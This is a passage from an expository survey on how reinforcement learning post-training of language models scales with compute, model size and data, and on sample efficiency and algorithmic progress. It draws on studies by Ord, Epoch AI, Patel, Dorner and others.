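*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* examines model size more systematically. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO. They defined the test loss $L$ as one minus the pass rate and fitted

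$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $E(N)$ sets the starting level. The slope $k(N)$ measures how much a model learns from each multiplication of compute. It grows with model size but can't exceed $K_{\max}$, and it reaches half that limit when $N = N_0$. One fit for the base models gave $K_{\max} = 0.135$ and $N_0$ = 13.1 billion. The middle column below follows from those values.

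| Parameters | Fall in test loss per tenfold compute | Pass rate at the end of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1% | 7.0% |
| 7 billion | 10% | 33.8% |
| 32 billion | 20% | 54.0% |
| 72 billion | 23% | 60.7% |
| No limit on size | 27% | – |

Increasing model size from 7 to 32 billion parameters doubles the benefit of a tenfold increase in compute, but a further increase to 72 billion adds only three points. The 32-billion model initially outperformed the 72-billion one at the same compute, because a smaller model can take more training steps. A fit on the models up to 32 billion parameters predicted the 72-billion model's slope well. The formula also fitted Llama 3 models, although their slopes were lower, with a $K_{\max}$ of 0.089.

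If this power law held indefinitely, the pass rate would eventually reach 100%, but Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that it wouldn't. The two findings are compatible if the Qwen runs cover mainly the rising middle of an S-curve, where a power law fits well. The researchers who did those runs seem to think so too, since their appendix proposes an S-shaped formula with a minimum loss for each model size.

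Neither study gives much reason to expect that RL in one subject will improve performance in others. After RL on mathematics, the Qwen models improved on other mathematics tests, but their scores in programming and science hardly changed, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles. The supply of problems was less of a constraint, because problems could be reused. With the total number of training samples fixed, using each problem up to 25 times did no significant harm, though using it 100 times led to overfitting.

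### How to divide the compute

A developer with a fixed RL budget has to choose the number of problems per batch, rollouts per problem, and update steps. Multiplying the three gives the total number of rollouts. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) varied all three over about 120,000 GPU-hours with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget, then levelled off. On easy problems, with 32 problems per batch, it levelled off at 512, and runs with up to 2,048 did no better. On hard problems it levelled off earlier.

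More rollouts made success more reliable on easy problems, which the starting model solved 30% to 60% of the time, and uncovered rare successes on hard problems, which it solved at most about 6% of the time. Khatri and colleagues found almost no difference between 8 and 32 rollouts per prompt, but they kept the batch the same size by using fewer prompts. Cheng and colleagues let the batch grow, so both results fit the view that larger batches help in long runs.

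*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) includes the compute used to score rollouts in the budget, which matters when a second model does the scoring. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) covers RL outside language modelling and reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in training compute.

The larger decision is how to divide compute between pretraining and RL. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* studies this in chess, where small models can play well enough to make many full training runs practical. Each model went through pretraining on human games, SFT on lines of possible moves, and then RL on puzzles with one correct solution. With a small total compute budget, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because RL improved weak starting models little. RL's best share rose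 as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.

Longer pretraining also made RL more productive. The gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, and a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same tendency. The rising RL share, however, applies to models given one attempt at each puzzle. When models had 16 attempts, RL helped the larger ones little, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. The chess result supports devoting more compute to RL as budgets grow, but it can't establish the right percentage for a frontier model.

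### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

The studies above used far less compute than frontier developers do. The public evidence on the largest RL runs consists mostly of a few charts from OpenAI. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord used these charts to estimate how much RL compute a given improvement takes. Ord revised the essay as a paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the following month.

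When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of AIME scores. One showed the effect of more RL compute, and the other showed the effect of more inference compute, meaning more reasoning when answering. Both charts covered about a 100-fold range of compute on a logarithmic axis. A later chart covered a 10,000-fold range of RL compute for o1 and its successor, o3. The scores below are Ord's readings of the charts.

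| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100× | 20% → 80% | 30 |
| o1, RL | 100× | 33% → 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000× | 26% → 88% | 15.5 |

A tenfold increase in RL compute raised scores by about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Going from 20% to 80% took two tenfold increases in inference compute, so it would take about four in RL compute, or 10,000 times as much. The unrounded slopes in the table give 4,300 to 7,400 times, which is close enough for an estimate of this kind.

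Ord checked the ratio against charts that compare models at different answer lengths. If the ratio holds, ten times as much RL compute should help about as much as three times as many reasoning tokens, since the square root of 10 is 3.2. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3. But Ord had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute and inferred a further tenfold increase from the pattern, so that comparison doesn't test the ratio independently.

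The estimate of 1,000,000 times combines this ratio with two further assumptions:

1. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute.
2. Matching 100 times more training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. Ord took this from a 2021 study of board games and a 2023 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI.
3. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference. A factor of 1,000 is three of them, so RL needs six, or 1,000,000 times as much compute.

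Because the steps multiply, small changes have large effects. If 100 times more inference compute were enough in the second step, the result would be 10,000 instead of 1,000,000. Ord calls the figure an educated guess.

He concludes that RL was a compute-efficient way to improve models only while it used much less compute than pretraining. The table shows why, using pretraining compute as the unit.

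| RL compute | Total training compute | Total after ten times more RL | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.1× |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 1 | 2 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 10 | 11 | 101 | 9.2× |

Ord uses the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase in RL compute raises total training compute 5.5 times. In October 2025, he expected a further tenfold increase in RL compute to bring one more jump in reasoning ability, after which scaling RL would require large increases in total compute. The paper version allows for "another jump or two" from a factor of 10 or 100. Frontier models have kept improving since then, but developers also improved pretraining, data and algorithms, so this doesn't show whether he was right.

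### Better answers or longer reasoning

RL can help a model give better answers of the same length, and it can also teach it to make good use of much longer reasoning. The difference matters because a developer pays for training once but for long reasoning every time someone uses the model.

Ord separated the effect of reinforcement-learning training from the effect of longer reasoning by comparing Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. On AIME, Sonnet 3.7's score rose steadily with the number of tokens it used. The trend implied that Sonnet 3.7 would score only slightly higher than Sonnet 3.6 with answers of the same length. Most of the improvement came from reasoning about 30 times as long. The first reasoning models may have needed only about 1% more training compute, but their best scores took about 30 times as much compute per answer.

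RL still mattered because it made the extra tokens useful. Sonnet 3.6 could not simply have reasoned for 30 times as long with the same success. The comparison also covers only one pair of models on one kind of mathematics. By Ord's ratio, RL plays a larger role in later models, accounting for a third of the combined gain when a developer increases RL and inference compute by the same factor.

Epoch AI's reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), accepts much of this. It agrees that, on tasks a model can already solve, more inference often seems to improve results more efficiently than more RL. But RL also lets models complete tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference compute. Epoch agrees with Ord that RL achieves this largely by making longer outputs productive, and many of these tasks require many steps.

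### Objections to the estimates

Ord suggested that RL scales poorly because each rollout provides so little information. Critics replied that a constant inefficiency, as noted earlier, doesn't make the returns diminish faster. If a score $S$ rises with the logarithm of compute, and RL needs 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining at every level, the slope $b$ stays the same:

$$S = a + b \log_{10}\frac{C}{10{,}000} = (a - 4b) + b \log_{10} C$$

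To explain a flatter slope, RL has to become less efficient as training continues.

Ord accepts this and suggests that longer rollouts may explain it. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the average rollout grew from about 500 to about 9,000 tokens over 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps, so 100 times as much compute allows only 10 times as many steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps would then rise half as much for a tenfold increase in compute as for a tenfold increase in steps.

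Longer rollouts would make RL need twice as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, so a 100-fold increase in pretraining would correspond to a 10,000-fold increase in RL. Ord's million-fold estimate implies three times as many, so longer rollouts can explain only part of it. Developers could also limit the effect by controlling rollout length, but Khatri and colleagues' results with longer rollouts suggest that this could lower the performance ceiling.

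Another possible cause is a shortage of good tasks. RL compute started from such a low level that multiplying it was easier than multiplying the number of tasks, and a model that keeps training on too few tasks may stop improving on other tasks. If so, the slope should improve as developers invest in tasks, which they appear to be doing. Barber and Denain, in Epoch AI's newsletter, cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on RL environments, the tasks and software in which models practise.

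Epoch AI objects that the data are limited. The o1 charts have few points, their axes lack numbers, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. Ord's paper version includes a later copy of the o1 charts that marks relative compute, which partly resolves the complaint about the axes. It doesn't add data from other developers, and the only RL training curves come from one benchmark.

Epoch also argues that better algorithms can make the slope steeper, citing Khatri and colleagues' comparison, in which ScaleRL's curve had more than twice the slope of GRPO's. It thinks OpenAI had little reason to optimise RL's use of compute when RL was a small part of the total, and that RL methods and tasks have probably improved considerably since. This is plausible, but a steep curve can still level off. ScaleRL's standard run rose quickly but would never have passed 61% on its own test. A better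 algorithm helps at the frontier only if it also raises this ceiling, or if developers keep raising it with larger models and new tasks.

Epoch's other reply is that the price of long reasoning falls quickly for any fixed level of ability. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to do the same, at about a third of the cost. The extra cost of inference may therefore be temporary for any particular task, but it remains for anyone who wants the best available performance, because the hardest tasks keep requiring the newest models and long outputs. Epoch only recommends caution about the 10,000-fold figure itself and gives no estimate of its own.

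### RL's share of frontier compute

Developers have published only scattered figures on RL compute. DeepSeek reported about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues give as 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI has said that o3 used about ten times as much RL compute as o1, but hasn't said how either amount compared with pretraining compute. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart that Ord reads as showing RL compute roughly equal to pretraining compute.

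Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing article, cites the coding company Cursor as saying that its Composer 1.5 model used more compute for RL than for pretraining its base model. The article also claims that this is now true at frontier laboratories in general, but one specialised coding model doesn't establish that.

Outside estimates suggest that RL uses a large and growing share of training compute, but they don't measure that share directly. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not yet use as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but were probably close. The research firm SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training and RL. If this is correct, it shows how much RL mattered to those models, but not how much compute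 it used. Kantrowitz reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (2026) that the data company Scale AI now works mostly on RL. This reflects demand for RL data, which can grow faster than RL compute.

RL's share of training compute also depends on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that RL uses 5% to 20% of a GPU's maximum speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining, because generating rollouts leaves much of the hardware idle. At the midpoints of these ranges, a GPU performs half as many FLOP in an hour of RL as in an hour of pretraining. If a developer divided its GPU time equally between the two, RL would account for half of its GPU-hours but a third of its FLOP.

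## Do newer models need fewer samples?

Developers can improve RL by adding compute or by finding methods that learn more from each sample. Researchers have tracked sample efficiency most carefully in agents that learn games and simulated control from scratch, where frames and environment steps are easy to count and no pretraining complicates the comparison. Those agents have become far more sample-efficient, but it is much harder to establish whether language models have too.

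### Games and simulated control

Dorner (2021) measured the trend in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* by fixing a score and counting how many samples each new algorithm needed to reach it. Sample efficiency doubles when that number halves. Comparing scores at a fixed number of samples would be harder to interpret, because doubling a game score doesn't mean playing twice as well. Dorner read the numbers off published training curves, tracked the best result to date as new papers appeared, and fitted an exponential to those best results.

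| Tasks | Time for sample efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | 10 to 18 months |
| Simulated control, with exact positions and speeds as input | 5 to 24 months |
| Simulated control, with images as input | 4 to 9 months |

The spread comes from the choice of task and target score. On Atari, the doubling time was 11 months for matching the score of DQN, a 2015 agent that learned from the screen image, and 18 months for matching a stronger agent from 2017.

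Over the same years, the most ambitious projects used more samples. Frames per game rose from 200 million for DQN to 90 billion, a 450-fold increase in about five years. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, calculates that 200 million frames equal 38.5 days of continuous play and 100 billion equal 52.7 years, which is longer than Atari games had existed. Developers had little reason to use fewer frames, since one simulator could produce a billion for $25.

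The best median score on Atari doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, and about every 23 months with 200 million frames per game. Dorner concludes that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples, and the rest from better algorithms and more compute, though few data points support either trend.

Almost all the gains in sample efficiency came from off-policy algorithms, which store each sample and train on it many times. Some gains needed no new algorithm. Retuning Rainbow, a successor to DQN, to update more often per sample made it more than ten times as sample-efficient at low sample counts, though one such version used 32 times as much compute per sample. Part of the trend therefore reflects a new interest in saving samples, and retuning can't keep producing gains of that size. Dorner also warns against extrapolating the trend, because on one walking task it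 implied that a single sample would be enough within six and a half years.

### Atari in two hours

Later work concentrated on Atari 100k, a test that gives an agent 100,000 steps (400,000 frames) in each of 26 games. That is about two hours of play per game, and the people who set the human baseline also had two hours to practise. A score of 0% matches random play and 100% matches the human baseline. The results below come from *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

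| Agent | Approach | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | Practises in a learned video model of the game | 44% | 14% |
| MuZero | Searches ahead with a learned model | 56% | 23% |
| EfficientZero | MuZero with three changes for scarce data | 194% | 109% |
| DreamerV3 | Practises in a compact learned model | 112% | 49% |
| BBF | Larger network, many updates per step | 225% | 92% |
| EfficientZero V2 | Cheaper search, better use of old data | 243% | 129% |

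*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, which did about as well as DQN on these games with one five-hundredth of the data. DQN had scored a mean of 220% and a median of 96% with 200 million frames. A 500-fold gain between early 2015 and late 2021 means sample efficiency doubled about every nine months, slightly faster than Dorner's range for Atari.

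EfficientZero relies on a world model, a network that predicts what an action will lead to:

1. The agent turns the screen image into a compact list of numbers, the state.
2. The world model predicts the next state and reward for possible moves.
3. A tree search explores 50 simulated continuations, and the agent picks its move from the result.
4. The agent stores the real outcome and trains on it repeatedly. Each time, it searches again from the old position with its latest networks, which gives it better targets.

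Ye and colleagues removed each of their three changes in turn and found that the largest gain came from training the predicted next state to match the state computed from the next real image. A state contains at least a few hundred numbers, while a reward is only one, so each step gives the model much more to learn from. This is supervised training inside an RL agent, and it fits Thinking Machines' suggestion that an RL agent could learn more by predicting its observations.

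| Version of EfficientZero | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 194% | 109% |
| Without matching predicted and real states | 88% | 34% |
| Predicting each reward separately, not the sum over several steps | 148% | 55% |
| Without correcting for outdated moves in stored data | 148% | 84% |

All this takes a lot of computation per sample. EfficientZero made 120,000 updates on 256 positions each, so it used each real step about 300 times. It repeated the 50-continuation search for nearly all of those positions, which took about 1.5 billion simulated steps, or 15,000 for each real one.

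Total computation can still be modest because the networks are small. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports about 3.5 hours of training per game on a machine with consumer graphics cards. Search now needs less computation too. On simulated control tasks, EfficientZero V2 evaluates 32 imagined states per decision and performs about as well as a competing method that evaluates 9,216.

However, a world model isn't essential, since BBF comes close to EfficientZero V2 without one. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a larger network helped BBF most, followed by more updates per observation and periodic partial resets, which keep the network able to learn. The best agents all reuse each sample heavily.

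An agent that reaches "human level" on average in this test can also play some games far worse than a person. EfficientZero V2 beats the human baseline in 15 of the 26 games, and two of them, Breakout and Demon Attack, account for about 42% of its mean score. In Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, it scores 100 points against a person's 69,571. Wang and colleagues also found that EfficientZero V2's lead over other agents shrinks as the agents get more data. Methods for saving samples help most when samples are scarce, and text was plentiful for most of the history of language models.

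### The claim that data drove progress

Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that it isn't clear language models have become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He thinks they improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data. He counts RL as a way of producing data, since it uses compute to find good rollouts for the model to learn from.

Much of the data is narrow and expensive. Patel describes job listings for people who convert old documents into polished Word files, or write realistic securities filings, so that models can learn those tasks. He says at least hundreds of experts are needed to write examples and grading criteria for each skill. A student might do a textbook exercise once or twice, while GRPO can generate hundreds to thousands of rollouts for one task.

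His other evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI estimate. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting answers from a public model but can't copy training tricks that way, so catching up would take longer if tricks drove most of the progress.

The four-month lag fits his explanation, but methods also spread quickly when developers publish them, as DeepSeek did with GRPO. The lag could therefore mean that developers have similar data, similar methods, or both.

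Part of the disagreement is about what counts as sample efficiency. If a developer filters its text and the model then reaches the same score with half the tokens, the model has become more sample-efficient, even though the learning method is unchanged. Patel means the efficiency of the learning method. Measuring that would require training with old and new methods on identical data. Dorner's games allow this, but public comparisons of frontier models don't. The compute needed for a given ability has fallen quickly, but it can fall even if the amount of data needed doesn't.

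### Comparison with people

Patel supports his case by comparing how much data people and models learn from. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that comes to 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. He puts frontier training data at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

| Training data | Ratio to 200 million tokens |
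|---|---|
| 10 trillion tokens | 50,000 |
| 36 trillion (Qwen3) | 180,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |

The ratio is "close to a million fold" only with about 200 trillion tokens, at the top of his range, but even his lowest figure is very large.

But a child takes in images as well as words. Koch and colleagues (2006) estimated that the human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. By age 12, a child has been awake for about 200 million seconds, so the retina has sent about 2 × 10¹⁵ bits. At Ord's 3 bits per token, the model's 40 trillion tokens carry 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the child has received about 17 times as much data as the model.

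Counting raw bits exaggerates the child's advantage in data, because most of what people see is repetitive. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay by the writer Gwern, estimates that an image contains the equivalent of only a few hundred or thousand tokens. Patel estimates that everything a person senses before adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. By that estimate, models would still have 100 to 10,000 times as much data.

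Both writers also point out that blind and deaf people can be as intelligent as anyone else. This is good evidence that human intelligence doesn't depend on how much a person sees or hears. Sensory experience may still matter, since a blind person still learns from touch, movement and hearing.

Evolution may have given people a head start, but it can't have passed on anything like a trained model. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each carrying at most 2 bits, so it holds at most 0.75 gigabytes. Patel says 3 gigabytes, but either figure is far smaller than the terabytes that frontier models take up. He thinks evolution supplied something closer to the settings and objectives of learning. A small amount of the right information can still be very valuable, as the experiment with 13 trained parameters showed.

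### How much data larger models could save

Larger models learn more from each token, so perhaps people need less data because their brains are bigger. Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, with about 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. He replies that even unlimited size would cut the data needed by only about ten times. The claim follows from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

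$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens. The other terms are the extra loss from having too few parameters and too few tokens.

Compute is about $6ND$. For a given amount of compute, the loss is lowest when

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

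The parameter term then equals $\beta/\alpha$ times the data term. With unlimited parameters, the parameter term disappears, so the data term can grow by a factor of $1 + \beta/\alpha$ without raising the loss. Because the data term is proportional to $D^{-\beta}$, the number of tokens can shrink by a factor of

$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$, give 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the law in 2024 and found exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, which give 7.1. The same formula gives the saving for finite increases in size.

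| Increase in parameters | Data saving, 2022 fit | Data saving, 2024 refit | Increase in compute, 2022 fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 3.7× | 3.5× | 2.7× |
| 20× | 4.5× | 4.1× | 4.4× |
| 100× | 6.0× | 5.3× | 17× |
| Unlimited | 8.5× | 7.1× | Unlimited |

On Patel's numbers, a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses would be 20 times larger and need about a quarter of the data. This supports his claim that size alone accounts for far less than a factor of 50,000.

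The limit assumes that the model starts with the best balance of parameters and data, but developers often train smaller models on more text because small models are cheaper to run. If a model trains on ten times as many tokens as that balance calls for, the parameter term makes up more of its remaining loss, and the limit rises to about 29 under both fits. The limit also depends on extrapolating the formula far beyond any model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained.

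It is even less informative about better learning methods, which could change $B$ and $\beta$ themselves. A method that halved $B$ would cut the data needed to about a twelfth with the 2022 exponents, or about a seventh with the refit, without a larger model. Patel's conclusion that people are on a different curve is compatible with this, but it doesn't show how hard a better curve would be to find.

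The law in his argument also concerns the loss in predicting text, while his comparison with people concerns general ability. Gwern notes that even small language models seem to predict the next token better than people do. A person who has encountered 200 million words therefore hasn't matched a frontier model's loss with less data. People become capable in other ways despite predicting text worse, so the law can't predict how much data a model would need to become capable the way people do.

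### Prior knowledge and world models

A common objection to comparisons like Patel's is that they overstate how efficiently people learn. An adult who learns a new game already knows about objects, gravity, keys and ladders, whereas an Atari agent starts with none of this knowledge. Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much this knowledge matters by redrawing a simple platform game so that its objects looked unfamiliar. People took under two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the redrawn one. An RL agent playing a smaller version of the game did about as well without most of the familiar visual cues, because it had never relied on them.

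Pretrained language models have prior knowledge too, and they can often pick up a new notation from one example in the prompt. Gwern argues that neural networks roughly match people at learning from small amounts of data when the comparison is fair, for example when researchers remove people's advantage in prior knowledge. If so, most of the gap between people and neural networks comes from differences in prior knowledge rather than in learning ability.

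Patel answers that prior knowledge doesn't explain why models still need so much training to learn new skills after pretraining. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred teachers. The single-example RL experiment illustrates both positions, since the model needed only one problem but about 2 million attempts at it.

Another argument in the reply is that some models need more data because they are small, which is most plausible for driving. Tesla's current car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A human driver's brain has thousands of times as many synapses. A company that has to fit its model into a car must compensate with more data, so its mileage is weak evidence of how much data a larger network would need.

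Language models make little use of learned world models, which predict the results of actions. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that once the world model is accurate, an agent can practise entirely on its predictions and needs real experience only to build and correct the model. In 2025, Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game during training. GRPO, by contrast, learns only from real attempts. This may be sensible for programming tasks, because running the code takes less compute than predicting the result and is more accurate. World models promise more where real attempts are slow or expensive.

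The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes rejects much of this reply. He agrees that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of driving practice with a company's whole fleet is unfair. But he points out that no known algorithm could train on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. He doesn't accept that the only obstacle is that the model would be too large for a car or too expensive to train.

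The lack of such a system is evidence that something is missing, but it is weaker evidence than Byrnes suggests, because no company has trained a driving model of the brain's size on that kind of experience. Unused world models can't be the whole explanation, because Waymo and Tesla already train their driving systems in learned simulators.

Byrnes also objects to using agents like EfficientZero as evidence about people. He argues that if an agent plays a hundred real games and simulates millions more, the simulated games count as part of its training. Human replay also takes time away from new experience, because a person replaying a memory isn't paying attention to the world. He therefore considers reused and simulated experience irrelevant to a comparison with people, and EfficientZero's 15,000 simulated steps for each real one support him. He does consider both valuable to a developer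 with plenty of compute and little data, and developers are increasingly in that position.

### Scarce text and ample compute

The simplest way to get more from a fixed amount of text is to train on it several times. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that four passes over the same text lowered the loss almost as much as one pass over four times as much text, which takes about the same compute. Further passes help less and less.

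A developer can also use compute to turn existing text into more text. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched a training corpus for pairs of documents on related subjects, trained a model to write one document of a pair from the other, and used it to produce new documents for pretraining. They trained models with 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens and compared them with models that repeated the original text. The synthetic documents gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from having 20 times as much unique text.

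Scores don't rise in proportion to the amount of text, so this result doesn't mean the method saves 12 times as much data. It does show that ordinary training leaves useful information in a corpus unused, particularly about how documents relate to one another. Using that information takes extra compute to run the search, train the writing model and generate the new documents.

Training on data other than language can help a model learn language faster. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on about 160 million tokens from cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple local rules. Each sequence followed a different rule, so the model had to infer the rule from the sequence to predict what came next. It then learned ordinary text, code or mathematics 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model trained from scratch. The automata data also prepared the model better than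 1.6 billion tokens of web text did. Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers reset the model's attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones, so the model had probably learned a general skill in finding patterns.

Unlike synthetic documents, the automata saved compute as well as text. The gains are small compared with the 500-fold improvement on Atari, and the experiments are recent and far below frontier scale. They show that language models can learn more from the same text, but leave open whether frontier models already do.

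## How fast does the compute needed for a given ability fall?

Language models clearly need less compute to reach a given ability than they used to, but it is hard to tell whether they also need fewer samples. Researchers call the fall in compute algorithmic progress, although better data also contributes to it. Estimates range from about 1.6 to about 60 times less compute each year, partly because they measure different things.

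### Fixed performance and fixed compute

Researchers usually measure this fall by fixing a level of performance and tracking the least training compute needed to reach it. If an old training method needs 10²² FLOP to reach some score and a new one needs 10²¹, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 10.

The alternative is to fix the compute and track performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The post converts the higher score into a saving in compute by looking at how MMLU scores rose with compute among other GPT models. It finds that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

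In the best-known early measurement, Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented 15 image-recognition models. They found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that the result depends on the performance threshold chosen. Better algorithms seem to matter little if the threshold is easy enough for old models to reach with a little more compute, but they seem to account for nearly all the progress if it is so hard that old models might need an enormous amount.

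For language models, the standard early figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and added time to the Chinchilla scaling law:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N e^{g_N t})^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D e^{g_D t})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the number of years since a reference date, and $g_N$ and $g_D$ are the rates at which each parameter and each token, respectively, become more effective. After one year, a developer can reach the same loss with $e^{g_N}$ times fewer parameters and $e^{g_D}$ times fewer tokens. Since compute is about $6ND$, it falls by a factor of $e^{g_N + g_D}$. In the fit, the compute needed halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year that most people round to 3.

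That figure is very uncertain. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that this assumption is false and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, the study's lead author, accepts in the Epoch AI post that the objection may be devastating.

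Two other figures agree with this estimate for pretraining, but they are only weak support for it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both. One is a guess of about 4 times a year, made in 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The other, about 3 times a year, comes from a study of what companies charge for running open models, so it concerns the cost of using models, not of training them.

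### One scale for many benchmarks

Benchmarks measure useful abilities more directly than loss does, but most of them last only a few years before the best models approach full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks into one long scale. They assumed that the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ follows

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

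$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and the easy one has a difficulty of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is also 1. It scores 12% on the hard benchmark, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at 2. A new model, tested only on the hard benchmark, scores 88%, so its capability is 3. Because the old model was tested on both benchmarks, researchers can compare the new model with any model tested only on the easy one.

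In the real fit, Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only differences in capability affect the scores, so they had to choose a zero point and a unit. They gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the same method with rescaled numbers and newer data.

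The next step relates capability to training compute $F$:

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

The slope $k$ gives the effect of compute, and $b$ captures everything else, including algorithms and data. To estimate $k$, Ho, Denain and colleagues compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, since models of one generation share a training recipe. The average slope was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. Among the most capable models of each date, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year, which is the annual gain in capability at fixed compute. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

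| Models used to estimate $k$ | $k$ | Fall in compute per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× | 2–10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× | 1–10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× | 7–50× |

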